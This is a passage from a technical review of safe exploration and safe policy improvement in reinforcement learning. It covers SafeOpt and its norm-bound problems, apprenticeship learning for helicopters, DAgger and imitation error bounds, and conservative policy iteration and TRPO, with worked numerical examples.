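Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere, the measurement is exact and $y = 2$. At a nearby point with covariance 0.8, the prediction is 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. At a distant point with covariance 0.1, the prediction is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.995, so the agent has learned almost nothing about that point. With more data, the formulas use matrices but work in the same way.

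In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate the disturbance in each state. They bounded it by the mean plus or minus two or three standard deviations and computed the safe region as before. Such bounds can be wrong, so their controller compared the actual disturbance with the bounds during operation. When the disturbance came close to a bound, the controller shrank the region in which the learner was free to act. This protects the system if the bounds are correct along the boundary of at least one smaller region, whereas earlier methods needed them to be correct along the boundary of the full region.

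In one demonstration, a quadrotor began with a controller that did nothing, so it fell. The safe controller stopped the fall, and after about a minute of experimenting the quadrotor could roughly follow a set path. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues later developed the approach for use with any learning algorithm.

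Gaussian processes also helped with Lyapunov methods, which can estimate the region from which a given controller brings a system back to rest. If the model is imperfect, the estimated region can include states from which the real system won't recover. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) therefore worked on learning the region with Gaussian processes in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes*.

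### How SafeOpt expands its safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, considered a simpler problem with no changing states. An agent repeatedly picks a decision $x$, such as a therapy or the settings of a controller, and gets a noisy measurement of its unknown value $f(x)$. The goal is to find the decision with the highest value without ever picking one whose value is below a threshold $h$. No decision affects what the agent can do next, so unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, it doesn't have to make sure it can return to where it was.

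The SafeOpt algorithm starts from a seed set of decisions already known to be safe. In each round, a Gaussian process gives every decision $x$ a confidence interval from $\ell(x)$ to $u(x)$, the mean plus or minus $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones for that decision, so the intervals never widen.

It then certifies new decisions by assuming that $f$ can't change too quickly. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (here $L$ is a slope limit, known as a Lipschitz constant, and not a Lyapunov function), a safe decision $x$ certifies every $x'$ for which

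$$\ell(x) - L\, d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. With a lower bound of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and a slope limit of 2, $x$ certifies everything within a distance of 0.2. At that distance, the value has to be at least $0.9 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. But if the true slope limit is 5, it could be as low as $0.9 - 5 \times 0.2 = -0.1$, and the certificate is worthless.

SafeOpt tests a certified decision only if it is an expander or a potential maximiser. A decision is an expander if a good result could certify new decisions. Suppose $x$ has an upper bound of 1.3. Its true value might be high enough to certify decisions up to 0.4 away, so $x$ is an expander if any decision between 0.2 and 0.4 away is still uncertified. A decision is a potential maximiser if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound among the certified decisions. If another decision has a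 lower bound of 1.4, $x$ can't be the best, but it may still be worth testing as an expander.

Among all expanders and potential maximisers, the algorithm tests the one with the widest interval. A simpler rule always tests the certified decision with the highest upper bound. Sui and colleagues compared the two on 100 random functions, and the simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes skipped mediocre decisions at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum. Testing those decisions could have expanded the safe set to include better ones.

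### The best reachable decision

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never picks a decision below the threshold and, after a finite number of rounds, recommends one within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable value. A decision is reachable if an agent could certify it by starting from the seed set and expanding the certified set step by step, knowing $f$ only to within $\varepsilon$ on the decisions certified so far. The number of rounds needed grows with the number of reachable decisions and with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

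No safe algorithm is guaranteed to find the global maximum. Suppose $f$ has two hills with a valley below the threshold between them, and the seed is on the lower hill. An agent that relies only on the slope limit can't certify any point across the valley as safe, so it will never learn that the other hill is higher.

SafeOpt can fail to cross a valley even when every point in it is safe. It works with a finite list of decisions. If neighbouring decisions are 0.1 apart and the slope limit is 2, it can certify a neighbour only from a decision where $f$ is at least 0.2 above the threshold, plus an allowance for measurement error. With a threshold of 0.5, it can't cross a safe stretch where $f$ is 0.65.

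The theorem assumes that the seed decisions are safe, the noise is bounded and the slope limit is correct. It also needs a bound $B$ on a measure of the function's complexity, which determines how wide the confidence intervals must be:

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide about the function. With $\delta = 0.05$, the tenth round would need intervals of plus or minus 211 standard deviations even if $B$ were negligible and $\gamma_t$ were only 1. An agent using such wide intervals would hardly ever certify anything new as safe.

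### Films, rats and a quadrotor

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on two sets of recorded data. The first contained ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. The algorithm could recommend only films that the user had already rated, and the recorded rating served as the result. A recommendation counted as unsafe if its rating was below the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating of 5, SafeOpt first recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above that average. The fourth recommendation from a standard algorithm with no safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below it.

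The second data set contained recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries during 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. The aim was to find a configuration that produced strong activity without trying any that produced too little, since bad configurations can hinder recovery and are often painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set, while the standard algorithm soon tried an unsafe configuration.

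These replays are encouraging, but no viewer or animal was at risk in them. Sui and colleagues also used the recorded stimulations to fit the kernel for the rat experiment, whereas a doctor treating a new patient would have to choose it beforehand. The algorithm still made unsafe film recommendations, although very rarely.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, put SafeOpt on a real machine. Their quadrotor had to move one metre sideways, and its controller set the tilt to

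$$k_1 \times (\text{distance from target}) + k_2 \times (\text{speed}).$$

The algorithm tuned the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$, starting from a pair that was stable but performed badly. It could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. Each experiment lasted five seconds, and the score penalised position error, movement and control effort. A score below a set threshold served as a warning of instability. The threshold had to be lower than the starting controller's score, because otherwise the algorithm could never have certified a neighbouring pair.

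In 30 experiments, the algorithm found a controller that moved the quadrotor quickly and smoothly, and none of the pairs it tried scored below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which also uses a Gaussian process to choose experiments but has no safety rule, would have begun with an unstable pair.

The algorithm that Berkenkamp and colleagues ran differed from the one in the theorem. They dropped the slope limit, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune, and certified a pair whenever its predicted score minus two standard deviations was above the threshold. Their success on real hardware therefore supports the general approach but doesn't test the proof. The evidence is also limited, because even 30 independent experiments without a violation would rule out only violation rates above about 10% at 95% confidence.

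### A bound that engineers can't calculate

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that all the implementations they knew of replaced the theoretical intervals with a shortcut, usually two, three or four standard deviations. Newer formulas give valid intervals much narrower than those from the original theorem, so an algorithm can now use them directly. But the formulas still require an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel generates.

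This norm is easiest to understand for a function made by adding copies of the kernel, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$. Its squared norm is

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i,x_j).$$

Suppose $k(x,x) = 1$, and $f$ is a scaled copy of the kernel centered at $x_1$ minus an equally large copy centered at $x_2$. If the points are so far apart that their covariance is 0, a difference of 1 between $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ requires a norm of 0.71. If they are close together, with a covariance of 0.9, the same difference requires a norm of 2.24. A function that changes sharply over short distances therefore has a large norm.

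Calculating the norm requires knowing the whole function, which is what the algorithm is used to learn. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer turn ordinary knowledge about a machine into a numerical bound. The engineer also cannot find a good value by trial and error, because SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one mistake may be unacceptable.

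They measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. The versions with a norm bound were supposed to be unsafe in at most 1% of runs.

| How the algorithm set its intervals | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
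| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with the common shortcut were unsafe, as were 1,338 of those with the norm bound of 2.5. These worst cases matter because the theorem guarantees safety for each function that meets its assumptions, and a user with a single machine can't average over a hundred others. The average rates were much lower, and below 1% with the bound of 2.5. Raising the bound for extra safety may keep the algorithm from ever leaving its starting point.

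In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) tell control engineers that it is currently impossible to ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a numerical bound on this norm.

Their alternative, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which certified decision to test. Given a slope limit $L$, a bound $E$ on the measurement noise and a safety threshold $h$, it uses a measurement $y$ at $x$ to certify every $x'$ with $y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. For example, if the measurement is 0.9, the noise is at most 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 and the slope limit is 2, LoSBO certifies every decision within 0.15 of $x$. If both bounds are correct, the certified decisions are certain to be safe, however badly the Gaussian process fits. LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the same tests and almost always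 managed to start exploring, but there is no proof that it will explore everything it could.

An engineer may be able to derive a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation, so it is more reasonable to ask for than a norm. Still, someone must know the limit in advance, because estimating it on the machine takes measurements that must themselves be safe. In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the limit from the true function and added 10%. A user who doesn't know the function can't do that, and an underestimate leads to false certificates, as in the example with slopes of 2 and 5.

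SafeOpt and LoSBO also search a grid of decisions, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. Fiedler and colleagues therefore developed another version that searches the safe region without a grid.

### Estimating the bound from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but tries to estimate it during the search. The fitted curve's norm tends to be smaller than the true function's, so the algorithm instead generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, averages their norms and adds a margin for sampling error. A neural network provides a first estimate, which the algorithm checks against this figure. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required bound fell from 5.71 with 5 measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

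This works if the true function's norm is no larger than the average over all such random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct counterexamples, especially when the true norm is large and there are few measurements. Their algorithm tuned a real pendulum for 15 experiments without a failure, but they had not yet proved that it was safe.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, gave a proof under a different assumption, that the true norm is like one more random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. The algorithm sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions and can discard nearly 80 of the largest before taking the next one as its bound. At their settings, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the entire search is safe with a probability of about 89%. This allows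 about an 11% chance of failure, compared with 1% in Fiedler and colleagues' tests.

The bound was too low for only 2 of 200 test functions. In a simple example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the optimum when it assumed 25. The new algorithm found the optimum safely. It also stayed safe in six simulated robot and vehicle tasks and in 30 experiments on a real pendulum. It estimates separate norms for small regions around past measurements, where the function is often smoother than it is overall, to explore faster and handle more parameters.

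However, the 200 test functions were random sums of kernels, much like the functions that the algorithm generated for comparison. A real machine's performance function may not resemble them, and Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it. Users no longer have to guess a number, but they still have to trust an assumption about functions that no one has observed.

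Their example of an unstable system shows why this could matter. If an error is multiplied by $a$ at every step, then after 100,000 steps it has almost vanished when $a = 0.9999$ but has grown about 22,000-fold when $a = 1.0001$. Performance can therefore be smooth throughout the region an agent has explored and collapse just beyond it.

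## Learning from a teacher instead of by trial

SafeOpt has to start from at least one decision already known to be safe. For many tasks much more is known, because a person or an existing controller can already do them. An agent can learn from such a teacher without the most dangerous part of exploration, but copying the teacher causes its own distribution shift.

### Flying the best policy in a fitted model

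In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) asked whether an agent that has watched a teacher still needs to explore deliberately. The question had practical importance for their work on autonomous helicopters. Their first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. They thought E3's deliberate search for unknown states was just as unsuitable for a real helicopter.

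Their own algorithm never deliberately explores. A teacher performs the task a number of times, and the algorithm fits a model of the transition probabilities to the recorded runs. It then finds the best policy in the model and tries it on the real machine. If the average return is about as good as the teacher's, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new runs to its data, refits the model and tries again. Control engineers often do much the same by hand. When a controller works in simulation but fails in reality, they adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure.

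Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm ends with a policy whose expected return is at most $\alpha$ below the teacher's. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with $1/\alpha$, $1/\delta$, the length of a run, the largest reward and the numbers of states and actions. They proved a similar result for continuous systems in which the next state is a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus noise.

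The proof works because every failure reveals an error in the model. In the model, the new policy does at least as well as the teacher's, since the algorithm could have chosen the teacher's policy instead. The model also predicts the teacher's return accurately, because it has plenty of data from the states the teacher visits. So if the new policy does clearly worse than the teacher in reality, the model must have overestimated the new policy's return. That can happen only if the policy is fairly likely to reach states where the model's transition probabilities are wrong. Flying the policy therefore produces data from those states, and the model can be corrected only a limited number of times before it is accurate everywhere.

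Even a poor teacher's demonstrations can be enough if they pass through the right states, because the proof requires only an initial model that is accurate for at least one good policy.

The theorem limits the number of failures but doesn't prevent them. If the teacher of the toy helicopter always stays high, the recorded runs contain no descents, and the model's predictions about them are guesses. If the model wrongly predicts that descending from low altitude increases the reward, the best policy in the model wrecks the helicopter, and the prediction is corrected only after the crash. The constants in the proof are also far from practical. For 10 states, 2 actions, runs of 10 steps, rewards of at most 1, $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the proof requires about 17 trillion demonstrations.

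Abbeel and Ng argued that the method was safe mostly from practical experience. They had flown many dozens of policies that were optimal in some model, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had.

### Aerobatics from ten demonstrations

The helicopter work that followed needed far less data than the theorem required. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reports the first autonomous completion of four manoeuvres, including a flip and a roll. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the mature method, which starts by using 20 minutes of piloted flight to fit a rough model for all the manoeuvres.

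The pilot then demonstrated each new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept the best five or so. No demonstration was perfect, and the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. They therefore treated each demonstration as a noisy copy of the pilot's intended path, flown faster in some places and slower in others, and inferred that path from all of them. The demonstrations also helped correct the rough model, whose predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to 3g in some manoeuvres. If the helicopter still flew badly, they added that flight's data to the model and tried again, as in the 2005 algorithm.

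The helicopters could learn a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. They were the first to fly loops and tic-tocs autonomously and to land autonomously without engine power, and they often flew better than the pilot. They also performed "chaos", which many consider the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, after the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot.

This is strong evidence that demonstrations can replace most trial and error on a dangerous machine, though the controllers followed set paths close to ones a person had already flown. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) calls the results stunning but notes that such approaches have limited ability to generalise to new circumstances.

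### Teachers who step in or answer questions

A teacher can also help while the agent is learning. In Clouse and Utgoff's 1992 work, the teacher decided when to step in. Clouse's 1996 thesis let the agent decide, by asking for help when its estimated values for the available actions were close together. This saves the teacher's time, but similar values don't reliably indicate danger. The agent asks needlessly when two actions are equally harmless and doesn't ask when it is confidently wrong about a dangerous one.

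García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, based the decision on familiarity instead. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, stores past states and the actions taken in them. A new state counts as known if it lies within a set distance of a stored one. In a known state, the agent repeats the action stored with the nearest state. In an unknown state, a baseline policy that performs safely but not very well takes over until the agent reaches a known state.

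The agent first learns to copy the baseline in this way, adding a case whenever the baseline has to act. It then tries to improve by adding random noise to its actions in known states. The size of the noise sets the level of risk. The agent learns only from runs whose total reward is close to the best so far, so it doesn't pick up bad habits from a crash.

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL in four simulations. In the parking task, the car started with a long, safe route around an obstacle and found a shorter one on the other side. At the risk level that earned the most reward, it collided an average of 78.8 times in 500 attempts. With much less noise, it never collided but hardly improved on the baseline. In one set of high-risk pole-balancing runs, the agent failed 126 times in the first 4,000 attempts but only 117 times in the next 8,000, because it learned to stay further from the point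 where the pole falls.

The helicopter task came from the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, and García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with the winning method. The averages in the last three rows cover 5,000 learning episodes.

| Policy | Average return per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −78,036 | None |
| Copy of the baseline | −85,130 | None |
| PI-SRL, medium risk | −36,020 | None |
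| PI-SRL, high risk | −15,140 | Few |
| Competition winner | −14,260 | Many more than PI-SRL |

The medium setting more than halved the baseline's losses with no crashes. In the fourth task, the agent managed a company against five competitors, setting prices, advertising and eight other quantities. It avoided bankruptcy at medium risk, but made the highest profits at high risk, where it went bankrupt a few times. Geibel and Wysotzki's method did worse on this task because the company didn't go bankrupt often enough for the agent to learn what led to bankruptcy.

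These results depend on a baseline that can rescue the agent. PI-SRL doesn't prove that its baseline can do this, whereas reachability analysis provides such a proof for a backup controller. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering after the copying stage, the copied policy kept hitting the wall even without exploration. They also suggest choosing the noise level by starting low and raising it until the agent performs well or the amount of damage is high. This is awkward for real machines, because a user may learn that the noise is too high only after it has caused damage.

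### Why small errors in imitation grow

One failed experiment with PI-SRL's helicopter suggests a more general problem, that a learner can fail even with many recorded examples of its teacher's actions. García and Fernández first stored every state and action from 100 episodes flown by the baseline, which made 600,000 cases. The copy built from these cases crashed continually. When they instead let the copy fly and called on the baseline only in unknown states, fewer than 50,000 cases were enough to fly safely.

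Bagnell illustrates the problem using the example of a learner that steers a car from camera images. The teacher is a good driver who stays near the centre of the road, so nearly all the training images show the road from there. The learner eventually steers a little wrong and sees the road from an unfamiliar angle, where it is more likely to make another mistake. It soon drives off the road. Recording more of the teacher's driving doesn't help much, because it produces more images from the centre.

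This is a covariate shift that the learner causes itself, because its actions change which images it sees. Importance weighting can't correct it if the teacher never visited the edge of the road.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the task takes $T$ decisions and each can cost at most 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the teacher at step $t$, in the states that the teacher visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the teacher would, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that it may be lost, and pay 1 at every step from $t$ to the end. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

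$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100 bad decisions, one for every step. A learner can reach this bound if it always takes a wrong turn at the first step and would make no other mistake on the teacher's route. Its average error is 1%, but it may spend all 100 steps on the wrong road. If the chance of error is instead 1% at every step and a wrong turn is permanent, the learner spends about 37 steps on the wrong road on average.

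If the learner instead has an error rate of 1% in the states it visits itself, it makes $T\varepsilon = 1$ mistake on average. A test on the teacher's recorded runs measures the error rate only in the states the teacher visited.

### DAgger

The obvious remedy is to train the learner on the states it reaches. In one early version, Ross and Bagnell trained a separate policy for each step, using the states that the earlier policies led to. This is impractical for a long drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a simpler algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

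1. Record the teacher doing the task, and train a policy to copy the teacher's actions.
2. Let the learned policy do the task, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the teacher what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the next training set includes examples of steering back. Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting what it learned. At the end, the user keeps the policy that performs best in a validation test.

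Ross and colleagues proved that after roughly $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies has an error rate close to $\varepsilon_N$ in the states it reaches itself, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the data together. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a training method whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Since each round tests the current policy in the states it reaches, a low average error means that at least one policy performs well even in the states its own mistakes lead to. If no policy can fit the combined data well, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

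For other measures of cost, the bound on the extra cost is about $uT\varepsilon_N$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver can always get back to the centre within a few steps, $u$ is small. But if the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, the teacher can't recover either, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound grows with $T^2$ again. DAgger's advantage over plain imitation therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable, an assumption much like ergodicity.

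### Racing karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner chose a steering angle five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Plain imitation didn't improve with more data, and by Bagnell's account it failed three or four times per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually mixes learned policies with the teacher's, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

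In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a plain imitator had no example of how to get past one it was already right up against, and often got stuck there. DAgger encountered these situations in later rounds and learned to jump out of them. It travelled an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,250 units long, or 3,030 when the teacher controlled Mario part of the time in the early rounds.

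The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read each word letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. Its accuracy rose from 83.6% with plain imitation to 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input, so errors compound less and DAgger has less to correct.

DAgger has since worked on real machines. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. Most of its failures came from its narrow field of view. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

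### Who is in control while the data is collected

DAgger produces a safer final policy, but it lets worse policies act during training. While it collects data, the learner drives and the teacher's corrections are recorded but not applied, so they can't prevent a bad turn. The kart-racing game puts the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, but a real car can't be reset this way. Letting the teacher drive part of the time reduces the danger, although the original algorithm chooses those times at random and may leave the learner in control when it most needs help.

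PI-SRL's copying stage avoids some of this danger because the baseline acts in any state that looks unfamiliar. Later versions of DAgger added similar protection. Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second model to predict when the learner would depart from the teacher, and gave the teacher control at those moments. Kelly and colleagues (2018) let a human driver take over whenever the situation looked unsafe, and trained the learner on what the driver did next. The training data then contains fewer of the learner's worst mistakes, but it includes examples of recovery from the states just before them. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence used human corrections of this kind to train its model π*0.6, along with demonstrations and the robots' own experience.

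### The quadratic bound revisited

Later theory has changed how researchers interpret the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how many demonstrations a learner needs instead of fixing its error per step. Suppose the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, and its policy is one of a million candidates. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with the teacher throughout 1,000 demonstrations. A policy that departs from the teacher in more than 1.7% of runs has less than one chance in 20 million of agreeing in all of them. Because there are only a million candidates, the chosen policy departs in at most 1.7% of runs with 95% confidence, however long the runs are.

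The extra loss then grows only linearly, to at most $0.017T$. This is consistent with the older result. For runs of 100 steps with at most one wrong action each, the average error per step is at most 0.00017, so $0.017T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ both give 1.7. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error per step falls as $T$ rises. Foster and colleagues also showed that, in this setting, methods such as DAgger can't improve on plain imitation without further assumptions. But the result assumes that the learner can represent the teacher's policy, which Bagnell considers far too strict in general.

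A robot arm's movements are continuous, so a learner never copies them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when small disturbances to the robot die out by themselves. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, which may help explain their popularity in robotics.

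Language models have the same problem when they learn to copy text, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. In on-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues described in 2023, a small model writes its own answers and a larger one supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next word. This method is close to DAgger, and Alibaba used it to train its smaller Qwen3 models in 2025. A bad practice answer does no harm if nobody uses it, but an agent that can delete files or send payments is more like the kart. Its developers need either a simulated environment or a teacher who can intervene before an action takes effect.

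The 2025 paper that posed the "Heaven or Hell" problem, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, gives a guarantee for the second option. Its agent can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar states. Both the reward it loses relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are permanent. PI-SRL also assumed that similar states call for similar actions, but had no such proof. The guarantee requires a mentor available whenever the agent asks, and a measure of similarity that doesn't place a safe state close to a deadly one.

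## Changing a policy only when data show it is no worse

Few organisations have a mentor who can answer every question a learning agent asks, but many have a policy already in use, such as a set of rules for choosing advertisements, and records of what happened under it. Safe policy improvement means replacing this baseline policy only when data show with a chosen confidence that the new one is no worse. Early work kept each change small enough for a theorem to limit how much worse the policy could become. Later work tested a proposed policy on the existing records before anyone used it.

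### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, estimates how good each action is under the current policy and then switches to the action with the highest estimate in every state. The new policy is never worse if the estimates are exact, but if they are off by up to $e$, the value of a state can fall by as much as $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $18e$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

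Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the full switch. In their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, the agent follows the candidate policy with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step and the current policy $\pi$ otherwise. They proved that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

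Here $J$ is the expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so it lies between 0 and the largest possible reward $R$. The policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$ is the gain from letting the candidate choose a single action, averaged over the states the current policy visits, and $\epsilon$ is the largest such gain or loss in any one state.

The subtracted term accounts for the distribution shift that a new policy causes. Until the agent first takes one of the candidate's actions, it visits the same states as before, and $\mathbb{A}$ is accurate for those states. After that, it may reach new states where the candidate's actions could be terrible. When $\alpha$ is small, the gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the possible loss to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step always helps if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive.

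The safe step can be very small. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, Kakade and Langford's formula gives $\alpha = 0.0025$, so the agent follows the candidate on one step in 400. The guaranteed gain is $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$, or 0.00125. If the agent switched completely and $\epsilon$ were 1, the bound would allow a loss of 17, but $J$ can't fall by more than 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

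The algorithm stops after at most $72R^2/e^2$ rounds, where $e$ now measures how far the candidate's advantage may fall short of the best available. For $R = 1$ and $e = 0.1$, the limit is 7,200 rounds, however many states there are. But the agent must be able to restart from a spread of states that the designer chooses, which a helicopter in flight can't do. Improvement is guaranteed only for runs that begin from that spread, so performance from the real starting states may not improve at every round.

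*Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) derived tighter lower bounds on how much a new policy improves on the old one. Its algorithms choose the next policy by maximising such a bound, and stop when they find no policy that improves. One version lets the mixture of the old and new policies differ from state to state, so the agent can change more where the change is clearly good. The algorithms were tested on Blackjack and on small problems in which an agent walks along a chain of states.

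Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in a longer article also titled *Safe Policy Iteration*, replaced the largest difference between the two policies in any state with the average difference over the states visited. If the policies disagree completely in a state that accounts for 1% of visits and agree everywhere else, this change makes the measured difference and the penalty for it a hundred times smaller.

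### From a guarantee to a trust region

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, because the agent has to keep every earlier policy in the mixture. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of policies by measuring how much they differ. In terms of the ordinary expected return $J$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s D_{\text{KL}}(s), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

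$L$ is the return the new policy would have if it visited the same states as the old one, $D_{\text{KL}}(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in state $s$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update never makes the policy worse, provided that it uses the exact advantages.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is $39{,}600\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ and the predicted gain are both 1, and the current policy chooses each of two actions with probability 50%. The bound then guarantees an improvement only if the new probabilities stay between about 49.6% and 50.4%. Schulman and colleagues wanted larger steps, so they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit of 0.01 on the divergence, which allows probabilities between about 43% and 57%. They also limited the average divergence over states instead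 of the maximum, which was too hard to compute, and ignored errors in the estimated advantages.

The resulting algorithm, TRPO, is not guaranteed to improve the policy, though Schulman and colleagues write that it "tends to give monotonic improvement". It learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty never learned to make them hop or walk forward. On a pole-balancing task small enough to compute the maximum divergence, limiting the average divergence had much the same effect as limiting the maximum.

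*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later supplied part of the theory, a bound that uses the average divergence. Achiam and colleagues used a bound of this kind to limit how much worse a TRPO update can make the policy. This second bound has the same form as their bound on cost and is just as weak at typical settings, so the evidence that trust regions behave well is mostly experimental.

Researchers still use this analysis. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies the 2015 bound to language model agents. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) restores a guarantee for approximate values and reports that its versions of two standard deep learning algorithms satisfied their lower bounds on classical control tasks. *Deep SPI* (2025) bounds the gap between a policy's performance in a learned model and in the real environment,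 and tests the resulting algorithm on Atari games.

TRPO and conservative policy iteration run each new policy to collect new data. An organisation that can't risk even one bad update has to evaluate a new policy before running it.

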